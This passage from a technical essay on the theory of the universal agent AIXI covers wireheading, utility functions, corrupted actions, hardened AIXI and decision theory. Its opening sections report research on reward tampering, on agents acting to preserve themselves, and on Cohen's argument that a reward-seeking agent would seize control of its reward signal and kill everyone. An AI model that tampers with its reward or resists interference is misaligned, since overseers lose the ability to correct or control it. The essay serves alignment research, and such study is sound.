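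Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. A reward-maximiser with a delusion box already has the highest reward possible, so it only needs to keep the code that operates the box. In a simplified case where the only alternative program always reports a reward of 0, they argue that the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. This conclusion also depends on where zero falls in the range of rewards. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the box could deliver at most 0 per step, and an agent that counted death as 0 would have no reason to prefer the box to death.

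Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the box. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would find out for itself that it could control its reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for winning at chess. Its experience fits both the hypothesis that reward comes from winning and the hypothesis that reward comes from the memory cell where a computer records the winner. The agent can discover which is right by tampering with the cell.

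The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent thinks up hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no large bias against the hypothesis about the physical signal.
4. The experiment is cheap under both hypotheses.
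5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents whenever winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that if such an agent plans over the long term, it would take control of whatever it needed to secure its reward signal, and that everyone would die.

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, at least for computable worlds. Whether it meets the third depends on program length. Cohen accepts that an agent that had only seen chessboards might strongly favour the chess hypothesis, because a world consisting of a chessboard is far simpler to specify than the Earth with a computer on it. He expects the difference in length to be much smaller for an agent that works in the real world, which needs a model of the Earth anyway. The fourth assumption depends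 on the horizon. In an earlier example, AIXI left a lever untested because it had too few steps left to make up the reward lost by testing it, and Cohen says short-sightedness is a straightforward way to break this assumption.

The last two assumptions concern what is physically possible and how well people can defend themselves, and AIXI's definition settles neither. For AIXI the argument makes it likely that a long-lived agent with a cheap chance to test its reward channel would discover that the signal is what pays. How much damage would follow is less certain. (Whether AI systems trained in practice pursue reward at all is a separate dispute.)

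### Utility functions in place of reward

AIXI's planning rule works just as well if the designers replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each history of actions and percepts. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) describes an early proposal of this kind by a writer called Anja. Mennen objected that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, not the parts of the world it cannot observe. A utility function over histories does not automatically remove this difficulty. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has such a function and still uses the delusion box.

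Their knowledge-seeker is the exception. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent cannot plant new knowledge in its environment, since it already knows what it would plant. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake.

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) introduced the knowledge-seeking agent, which explores its world without a teacher. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the utility of one version as $-\log \xi(\text{history})$, so the agent seeks percepts to which its mixture assigns low probability. This works in deterministic worlds, where surprise always eliminates hypotheses. In a random world the agent can get stuck watching coin flips, because each flip surprises it by one bit even though the agent learns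 nothing from them.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by making the agent value the information that a percept gives about which hypothesis is true. Flips of a coin that the agent knows to be fair then have no value to it. They proved that the new agent ignores noise and avoids inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI may fail to do.

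Missing probability is a problem for knowledge-seeking agents too. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two equally likely environments. With probability 0.1, action $\alpha$ yields a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, and otherwise it yields nothing. Action $\beta$ yields a 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Only $\alpha$ can reveal which environment the agent is in. But an agent that seeks surprise without correcting for the missing probability values $\alpha$ at about 0.43 and $\beta$ at 0.5, so it chooses $\beta$ and learns nothing.

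Solomonoff's remedy is to normalise the probabilities, scaling them up at each step until they add up to one. This changes the values to 1 for $\alpha$ and 0 for $\beta$. But if the missing probability is a chance of death, the corrected agent has chosen a 90% risk of dying over a 50% risk without considering either.

### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision, whatever happens later. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous if the discounts add up to a finite number. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Without it, there may be none. They give the example of an agent that earns $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal.

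Under the death interpretation, $u$ must also give a value to histories that end. The designer can then choose how bad death is, and no longer has to accept the accidental 0. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. On this view the missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, and the agent doesn't know which. A semimeasure then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out what is missing. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy $\pi$ by the worst of them:

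$$V = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu^\pi)} \int u\,dp.$$

Here $\mathrm{Core}(\nu^\pi)$ is that set of distributions, and the integral is the expected utility under one of them. For bounded utilities, this minimum equals the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation has reward 0 forever, so the formula gives AIXI's usual value.

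The two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If missing probability means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would lower this value to 2/3, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

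The ignorance interpretation removes the anomaly about shifted rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the value of the worst continuation, so every policy loses the same amount and the agent's preferences don't change. Yet ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter admit this and leave open whether some form of normalisation would be better justified.

Pessimism has a computational advantage. If $u$ is continuous, and both $u$ and the environment are lower semicomputable, then the optimal worst-case value is also lower semicomputable. A program can start from the worst case and raise its estimate as it finds more of the probability that the environment assigns to actual percepts. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative, because finding a higher probability of survival may lower the estimate.

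The improvement does not make AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter's earlier approximations of AIXI do not benefit directly, because they needed only a limit-computable value. But lower semicomputability can help prove that AIXItl converges to AIXI as its limits on program length and running time grow.

None of this determines which utility function to use. Cohen objects that nobody can write a utility function of actions and observations, because it would have to encode what every sequence of them reveals about the world and how good that world is. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard considers knowledge-seeking too specialised for agents that people want to use, and instead defines utility on the agent's learned model of its environment. A designer would then have to find the things people care about in a model the agent built for itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and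 Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose design principles that remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen replies that their remedy for tampering with inputs works only if the designers can give the agent an accurate model of its environment, and AIXI was meant to work without being given one.

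## How should AIXI act after actions it did not choose?

Radiation can flip a bit in a robot's processor, or an engineer can stimulate one of its circuits, causing the robot to do something its program did not choose. This action corruption leaves the agent with an off-policy history, which is a history containing actions its own policy would not have chosen. What AIXI does next depends on a detail that its definition leaves open.

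### A gap in the definition

In its shortest form, the definition is

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} := \arg\max_{\pi} V_\xi^{\pi},$$

where $V_\xi^\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from the first step onwards if the mixture $\xi$ generates the percepts. Suppose the best first action is to pull the left lever. One policy pulls left, and would respond sensibly if it somehow found that it had pulled right. Another also pulls left, but would respond to a right pull by doing nothing for the rest of its life. If they otherwise act alike, both have the same value, because neither ever pulls right, so the $\arg\max$ does not choose between them.

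The definition doesn't specify what AIXI does after most histories. With two possible actions, a given list of ten percepts can be combined with 1,024 different sequences of ten actions. A deterministic policy can produce only one of these histories, and the definition specifies what AIXI does only after that one.

The one-line formula that alternates $\max$ and $\sum$ accepts any history, including one with actions AIXI did not choose, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that an optimal policy may ignore this formula off-policy. The original theory contains two different answers. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first writes a policy as a function of percepts alone. He removes past actions "by recursive substitution", since a deterministic policy and its percepts together determine everything the agent has done. The explicit formula that follows uses the actual history, including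 the actions. Hutter's theorem that both forms choose the same actions assumes that the policy alone determines the agent's actions, so the two forms can give different actions under action corruption.

### Accepting the record or recomputing it

The usual extension of AIXI keeps the actual history and maximises expected reward from there:

$$\pi(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{\pi} V_\xi^{\pi}(h_{<t}).$$

The agent is then like someone who takes over a video game halfway through. The previous player's mistakes show how the game responds to mistakes, but they give the new player no reason to expect more of them. AIXI treats past actions this way because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign them no probability, so a replaced action can't count against any hypothesis.

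Wyeth and Hutter devised the alternative, which Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. It needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI is deterministic. The agent then works out what it would have done at each past step, given the percepts it really received:

$$a^*_t := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}), \qquad \pi^{\text{hard}}(a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}) := a^*_t.$$

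The agent starts with $a^*_1$, the action AIXI takes before it has seen anything. It pairs this action with the first real percept, computes $a^*_2$ from the pair, and continues this way up to the present. The recorded actions $a_1 \ldots a_{t-1}$ have no effect on the result. Recomputing the past multiplies the running time by roughly $t$, but approximations of the agent remain limit-computable.

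The difference is clearest when the wires are crossed, so that each choice moves the opposite lever. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. The usual AIXI chooses left, but its history records a right pull with no reward. That gives it no reason to stop choosing left, so it does so forever and never gets any reward. Hardened AIXI's reconstructed history records that it chose left and got nothing, so it tries right. This moves the left lever, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

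### The radioactive room

Wyeth credits a less contrived example to Samuel Alexander, a reinforcement learning researcher. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip its bits and make it misbehave. Wyeth says ordinary AIXI would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to "just behave properly".

Suppose that in the room the correct move pays 1 and the wrong move pays 0, and that radiation replaces the chosen move with the other one half the time. Work outside always pays 0.7. The robot's first four visits might go like this:

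| Visit | Move chosen | Move carried out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 1 |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | 0 |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | 0 |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | 1 |

The usual AIXI learns from the last two columns. The correct move has been rewarded every time and the wrong move never has, so it values another visit, on which it intends to make the correct move, at 1. Since this is more than the 0.7 it would get outside, it goes back in. Over 100 visits it can expect a total reward of 50, when it could have had 70 outside. Each visit also makes it more confident in the simple rule. The odds of a rival hypothesis that treats each reward in the room as a coin flip, whatever the move, halve against that rule with each visit, so after 20 visits they have fallen by a factor of about a million.

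Hardened AIXI pairs the rewards with the moves in the second column. The first 0 refutes the hypothesis that choosing the correct move always earns a reward. As more rewards come in, hardened AIXI's estimate of the reward for a visit approaches 0.5, and it stays outside. If the radiation were weaker and replaced fewer than 30% of moves, the room would be the better place to work. An unlucky run of early zeros might still make hardened AIXI abandon such a room for good, just as ordinary AIXI can give up on a good lever too soon.

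Some effects of hardware don't require this repair. Wyeth discusses an example by the researcher Nate Soares, in which a box contains ten prizes and an agent may take one. The agent could get all ten by cracking the box open, but this takes a very long computation, and the prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI could not solve this problem because it doesn't know that it runs on hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that has experienced similar situations could predict the heat. The robot's problem is harder because radiation changes the robot's decisions, and ordinary AIXI plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

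The same fault appears in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action in each situation will lead to. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested it on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal and may pass over a bottle of whisky. Drinking gives a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replace the ones the agent chose, making the goal harder to reach. Q-learning learned to drink, while an evolutionary method, which compares only the total rewards of whole policies, learned to avoid the bottle.

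Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed its actions, provided that it keeps encountering every action in every situation. Its update rule evaluates actions as if the best available action will come next, as the $\max$ in AIXI's formula does. They add that Q-learning would learn to leave the whisky alone if its record contained each action as it was before the modification, because drunkenness would then be part of how the world responds to a choice. Hardened AIXI gets the same information by recomputing its choices, so it doesn't need its record of them to survive the radiation, but it does need an intact record of its percepts.

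### What hardened AIXI provably earns

Wyeth represents this kind of interference with a corruption function $f$. If the agent chooses $a_t$, then $f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}, e_{<t}, a_t)$ is the probability that its body carries out $a'_t$, given past actions and percepts. In the radioactive room, $f$ gives the chosen move and the other move probability 1/2 each. With crossed wires, it gives probability 1 to the lever the agent did not choose.

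We can think of the interference as something that happens to the policy. The agent then follows a corrupted policy, written $f \circ \pi$, in the original environment $\mu$. We can also count the interference as part of the world, which gives a new environment $\mu_f$ that accepts the agent's choices, corrupts them, and passes the results to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, e_{<i}, a_i).$$

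The sum covers every sequence of actions that the body might have carried out. The central theorem about hardened AIXI says that it earns exactly as much under corruption as ordinary AIXI earns when the corruption is part of the environment:

$$V_\mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{\text{hard}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}.$$

A list of percepts determines all of hardened AIXI's choices $a^*_1, a^*_2, \ldots$, whatever its body did. The probability of a particular sequence of executed actions together with these percepts is therefore found by multiplying, for each step, the probability that $f$ turns $a^*_i$ into the executed action by the probability that $\mu$ responds with the next percept. Summing these products over all sequences of executed actions gives, by definition, the probability that $\mu_f$ assigns to the percepts when its inputs are the choices $a^*$. Ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ makes the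 same choices after the same percepts, because the corruption happens outside it and its own record is always correct. The two agents therefore receive every list of percepts with the same probability, and since percepts include rewards, their expected rewards are equal too.

The proof fails for the usual AIXI in the corrupted setting because its next choice depends on which actions its body carried out. The terms in the sum then contain different choices, so the terms no longer add up to the probability $\mu_f$ gives for one sequence of choices.

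The argument for this result works for any deterministic policy, including a foolish one, because it only compares a policy with itself. The result also does not show that hardened AIXI earns the most that any agent could earn in $\mu_f$, since the comparison is with AIXI's own performance there, and AIXI may miss a good option by never trying it. But if $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is also computable and belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, with a description at most about as long as those of $\mu$ and $f$ combined. The guarantee that AIXI's predictions converge along the history it experiences therefore applies to hardened AIXI too.

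### Would hardened AIXI leave the anvil alone?

Hardened AIXI is a possible solution to the anvil problem. Before giving the agent powerful limbs, engineers let it learn about the outside world, and they interfere with its processor in harmless, reversible ways. Its movements then sometimes differ from its recomputed choices, and the differences follow the laws of physics. An agent that already has a good model of physics needs few extra bits to describe how electrodes in a certain box affect its movements. It can then infer that crushing the box might permanently corrupt its actions, perhaps leaving it without reward forever.

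This would give the agent a reason to protect itself without first having to suffer a huge punishment. Suppose the agent expects 500 more in reward and, as in the earlier cliff example, expects to gain 5 by taking the risk, which here is hitting its own computer. If harmless tampering has led it to assign even a 2% probability to the hypothesis that the blow will end all its reward, its expected loss is 10. This exceeds the gain, so the agent leaves the computer alone.

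But nobody has proved that the agent will reach 2%. The theorem about $f$ covers corruption that actually occurs, whereas to predict the anvil's effects the agent must extrapolate from an electrode to a kind of damage it has never experienced. Ockham's razor favours a general law about damage to the box, but whether AIXI's prior favours it strongly enough depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated.

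The agent also needs the right evidence. If its hardware has always worked, its recomputed choices match its record, and hardened AIXI acts just like ordinary AIXI. It may not be able to conclude that it runs on a computer just from seeing that computers exist. Its percepts should also show what its body did, for example through a mirror or a camera. The theorem does not require this, and the robot can learn to avoid the radioactive room from rewards alone. But those rewards are equally consistent with the hypotheses that the room gives low rewards and that radiation replaces the robot's moves. To recognize that an anvil is dangerous, the agent has to connect the mismatches with one particular box.

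If $f$ is not computable, the two expected rewards are still equal, but $\mu_f$ may fall outside the hypothesis class, in which case AIXI is not guaranteed to learn it. A second AIXI that chose when to interfere could cause this kind of corruption. Damage from radiation or a blow does not cause this problem if ordinary physics is computable.

Approximations of AIXI, unlike exact AIXI, can mistake the results of their own weaker past searches for interference from the environment. Imagine a chess program built on the same principle that searches four moves ahead in its first month and eight in its second. When it uses the deeper search to recompute the first month, many of its old moves differ from what it would now choose. Nothing interfered with those moves, but the program has to attribute the differences to its environment. It might conclude that extra computing power protects it from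 interference and start to seek more, or it might equally attribute the differences to something else that changed between the two months. Its reconstruction of the past may keep changing as the search improves, so it is hard to prove what the program would come to believe.

Hardened AIXI can also make better use of corrupted controls than some agents that treat their own actions as uncertain. One such agent is self-reflective AIXI, a later variant that predicts its actions and percepts together and learns from what its body does. If something always swaps two actions, Wyeth says, self-reflective AIXI selects the one it wants to happen and gets the other. Only hardened AIXI gets the reward in this case. Wyeth still considers self-reflective AIXI's choice fairly reasonable, on the grounds that a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants to take if it has control.

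### Freezing when the record looks wrong

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used the same comparison between recorded and recomputed actions for another purpose. It studies environments that can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it would do in situations that never arise. In one example, the environment first simulates how the agent would act after a certain action $b$, then gives a reward of 1 if the simulated action is $a$ and 0 otherwise. Two agents that never take $b$ can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in this one. The gap in AIXI's definition can therefore affect its rewards even when nothing corrupts its actions.

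Alexander and colleagues' "reality check" turns any deterministic agent into one that first examines its history. If the original agent would have taken all the recorded actions, the modified agent acts as the original would. Otherwise it freezes, repeating its response to the first percept forever. They prove that this never changes what happens in an ordinary environment, because the agent's real history always passes the check.

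The change can help when an environment rewards hypothetical behaviour. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. A Q-learner's behaviour depends on its rewards, so a history with the rewards set to 0 soon contains an action that the Q-learner would not have taken. With the reality check, the simulated agent then freezes, and from then on the environment rewards one fixed action, which the real agent can easily learn. Alexander and colleagues report that the change seemed to improve some standard agents in environments of this type.

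The proof that the reality check is harmless assumes that the agent's record contains the actions it chose. In the radioactive room, a single replaced action would make the robot treat its real history as impossible and try to repeat its first action for the rest of its life. Hardened AIXI detects the same mismatch, but it keeps choosing actions and uses the mismatch as evidence about the room.

### Learning from another policy's data

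In reinforcement learning, "off-policy" also describes learning what to do from data that another policy produced, such as recordings of a human driver. The recorded actions then differ from the agent's own choices because someone else made them, not because anything has gone wrong.

Kim and Lee define success in this setting through the self-optimising property. Let a historic policy $\pi'$, which the agent doesn't control, generate the history in an environment $\nu$. A policy $\pi$ is self-optimising for $\pi'$ and a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every $\nu$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

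$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. Here $V_\nu^*$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point, so an agent that takes over late enough does almost as well as one that knew the environment all along.

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if any policy has this property for a class of environments, then so does the policy that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that class. AIXI uses this rule with a particular class. The result holds whatever the past actions were, provided that the comparison policy also succeeds on histories with those actions.

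The proof rests on a short chain of inequalities. Let $w_\nu$ be the current weight of environment $\nu$, let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy known to do well. Then

$$w_\mu\,(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\text{AIXI}}) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}}) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}).$$

The first step holds because no shortfall is negative, so one term of the sum can't exceed the whole. The second holds because AIXI has the highest average value under these weights, and therefore the smallest average shortfall. If $\tilde\pi$ falls short by 0.01 on average and the true environment has a weight of 1/8, AIXI's shortfall in the true environment is at most 0.08. This bound tends to 0 as $\tilde\pi$'s average shortfall does, provided that the true environment's weight stays above some positive number. Hutter shows that this condition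 holds with probability 1.

The theorem applies only if some single policy succeeds in every environment in the class. No policy can approach the best average reward in both HeavenHell environments, where one unlucky first action is irreversible, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a class that contains both. Hutter proves that the condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. If rewards are discounted, the result also requires the agent to look further ahead as it gets older. The common geometric discount, which multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, does not meet this requirement.

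*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) goes beyond Markov processes, proving that a self-optimising policy exists for every countable class of "value-stable" environments, roughly those where an agent can recover from its mistakes. AIQI, a universal agent that predicts the return of each action without a model of the environment, lacks AIXI's advantage. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail to be self-optimising even where another policy succeeds.

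Hutter's theorem concerns the usual AIXI, which accepts recorded actions as given. In the earlier lever example, left always gives a reward of 1, while right gives 0 in a simple world and 2 in a more complex one. With a short horizon, AIXI never tries the right lever. But if someone else has pulled it once and received 2, the usual AIXI learns from the record which world it is in and pulls right from then on. Hardened AIXI ignores the recorded action. It reconstructs the history as if it had chosen left and received 2, which gives it no evidence about what choosing right would do.

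It could recover the lesson if its percepts showed which lever had moved, but it would also have to discover that its choices had no effect while the other person was playing and do have an effect now. An agent that learns from other people's actions and also works near radiation has to know whether a person or the radiation caused each mismatch, and neither extension of AIXI receives that information directly.

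## Must AIXI believe that its choices are free?

Someone who has failed three times to quit smoking can infer that a fourth attempt will probably fail too, and that their body is probably strongly dependent on nicotine. Neither AIXI nor hardened AIXI can draw either kind of conclusion from its own actions, because neither assigns them any probability.

The problem shows up in how AIXI weights its hypotheses. After the history $h_{<t}$, its weight for an environment $\nu$ is

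$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\parallel a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\parallel a_{<t})},$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight. An environment gains weight by predicting the percepts better than its rivals do. The actions are only inputs, so if two environments give the percepts the same probability, no sequence of actions, however odd, can favour one over the other. The planning formula has a similar gap, with a $\max$ where a prediction of the agent's next action would go.

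AIXI can doubt that its choices have any effect, since its hypothesis class includes environments where they change nothing. But no hypothesis in the class describes a cause that could have made AIXI choose differently, so it can't doubt that it is the one making the choices. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that AIXI believes it is free, since it has no alternative to weigh against that belief.

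### Predicting a choice while making it

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. Some hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that nobody can coherently treat an action as an open option and also assign a probability to doing it. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend this claim, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject it. Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 2002 that the case for the claim was weak and that, even if true, it would matter less to theories of rational choice than its supporters thought. Levi replied to him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

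One argument for the claim concerns bets. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally would pay $9 for a bet that returns $10 if they drink tea, and would then drink tea. They would pay just as much for a bet on coffee. If these prices measured belief, the person would give each drink a probability of 0.9, for a total of 1.8. But the bet seems to be at fault, because it changes the choice whose probability it is supposed to measure. Before anyone offered the bet, the person may already have had a good idea of what they would drink, based on years of breakfasts.

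Hájek rebuts this and several other arguments in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He also warns that gaps in our probabilities would cause problems. The usual formula defines the probability of $e$ given $a$ as the probability of both divided by the probability of $a$, so this conditional probability is undefined if $a$ has no probability. If the claim were true, such gaps would appear every time anyone deliberated. In a reply, Katia Vavova calls Hájek's attack on the arguments masterful but thinks the relation between deliberation and prediction is more complicated than he does.

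AIXI shows that an agent can have these gaps without its mathematics breaking down. It never has to divide by the probability of an action, because each of its environments directly specifies the probabilities of percepts for every sequence of actions. To that extent AIXI supports Levi's position. But Levi's claim covers only actions that someone is still deliberating about, and it allows people to treat last year's actions as evidence. AIXI's gap is much wider, because it assigns no probability to an action even long after taking it. Someone who agreed with Levi completely could still criticise AIXI for learning nothing from its own past behaviour.

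*Does deliberation limit prediction?* also considers the weaker claim that a free agent's action may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. Exact AIXI fits this description well. It is deterministic once it has a rule for breaking ties, and its definition fits on one line, but no program can compute its choices in general. This limits what other agents in its class can predict about AIXI, but it doesn't explain why AIXI should make no rough predictions about itself.

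Hutter has mostly left the question open. In a 2012 article, he listed whether machines and people can have free will among philosophical questions "with possibly inconvenient answers". He also asked there whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm. AIXI may well have a rough model of the box it runs on, but its planning formula never uses such a model to predict its next choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, describes agents that do predict their own actions. These agents start out uncertain about themselves and their environment, and learn about both as they act.

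### Does hardened AIXI know when it is free?

Wyeth has claimed that hardened AIXI believes it has free will exactly when it does. "Free will" here means that the agent's choices determine what its body does.

The argument compares a control model and a physics-only model, much like Christiano's, for a robot that can see its own arm in a mirror. The control model now takes as input the choices that hardened AIXI recomputes. While the hardware works, these choices match the arm's movements, and the control model does better. When engineers stimulate the robot's circuits, the movements no longer match the choices, and the physics-only model does better. A program that switches between the two can learn to recognise when each is right.

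Ordinary AIXI can't make this comparison. Its record contains the movements its body actually made, so what it sees in the mirror always matches the record, even when an electrode is moving the arm. Hardened AIXI improves on ordinary AIXI because it can test whether it controls its body.

But "exactly" is too strong. As in Christiano's example, the control model starts at a disadvantage and catches up only through choices that the physics-only model fails to predict. Suppose the disadvantage is 1,000 bits. If the physics-only model predicts yes-or-no choices with 90% accuracy, catching up takes about 2,100 of them. At 99.9% accuracy, it takes almost 88,000. An agent with very regular habits could therefore be in full control and still doubt it.

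Hardened AIXI can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a device forces the robot's arm to move, but always in the way the robot would have chosen. The movements in the mirror match the recomputed choices every time, so hardened AIXI concludes that it is in control when it isn't. It loses no reward from this mistake unless the device later behaves differently.

Control is also only part of the free-will problem. Hardened AIXI learns what its choices do, but it learns nothing about the world from having made them. This is reasonable in one respect, because its recomputed choices follow from its percepts and its own definition and so add no information to them. People can learn from their own choices because they don't know exactly how they make decisions. An agent has to be uncertain about its own policy to learn from its choices in the same way.

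### Joint AIXI

Hutter suggested the obvious fix in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). AIXI could treat its actions, like its percepts, as random variables drawn from a universal distribution, and then condition on them. He placed this idea nineteenth in a rough ranking of 28 open problems by importance. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter developed it into an agent they call joint AIXI.

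Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's original prior to the whole history as one sequence:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t).$$

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that gives probabilities for the actions as well as the percepts. To predict what will follow an action $a_t$, the agent conditions on the history and on the action itself:

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

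The numerator includes the probability that $\nu_i$ gave to every action so far and to $a_t$. A hypothesis therefore gains weight whenever the agent does what that hypothesis predicted. The agent then plans with these predictions as AIXI does, by alternating $\max$ and $\sum$.

For example, suppose two worlds are equally likely. The first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, whatever the agent does. The probability that the agent takes action A instead of action B also differs between the two worlds.

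| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for either action | 1 | 0 |
| Prior weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of action A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Joint AIXI's weight if it takes A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Joint AIXI's weight if it takes B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Joint AIXI values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, so it takes A. AIXI keeps the prior weights and values both actions at 0.5. If A also had a fee of 0.3, joint AIXI would still prefer it, by 0.6 to 0.1, even though the fee would make the agent worse off in both worlds.

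The error can also build up. Suppose the agent makes ten such choices before it sees any reward. If it takes A each time, its odds in favour of the first world rise to $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. But joint AIXI would also have taken A ten times in the second world, because it would have seen the same things and followed the same rule. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are wrong for this agent, and it keeps treating its own preference as evidence about which world it is in.

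But a connection between actions and worlds can be real. For example, another machine might have predicted the agent's choice by reading its program, as in Newcomb's problem. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such connections are common, because agents may share an origin or arrive independently at similar solutions. They also prove that under a Solomonoff prior over whole universes, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description. This is a good reason to allow for such connections, but an agent may still estimate a particular one incorrectly.

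The connection disappears if the agent's habits and its environment are independent. Suppose that in each of the two worlds, the agent is equally likely to be one that takes A with probability 0.9 or one that takes A with probability 0.1. Taking A is then evidence about which kind of agent it is, but the two worlds remain equally likely, so both actions are again worth 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter prove in general that if the prior weight of each policy-environment pair is the policy's weight times the environment's weight, the resulting beliefs about percepts match AIXI's up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI differs from AIXI because it also includes hypotheses in which a common cause affects both the agent and the rest of the world.

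### Causes, evidence and time

The two sides of this disagreement are called evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect on learning of it, and causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that act many times. In its setup, a hidden state $s$ may influence the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The two theories differ in what the agent uses as evidence about $s$ when it predicts its next percept.

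| Agent | Past actions | Action under consideration | Planned later actions | Belief about $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | No | No | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t})$ |
| Action-evidential | Yes | Yes | No | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ |
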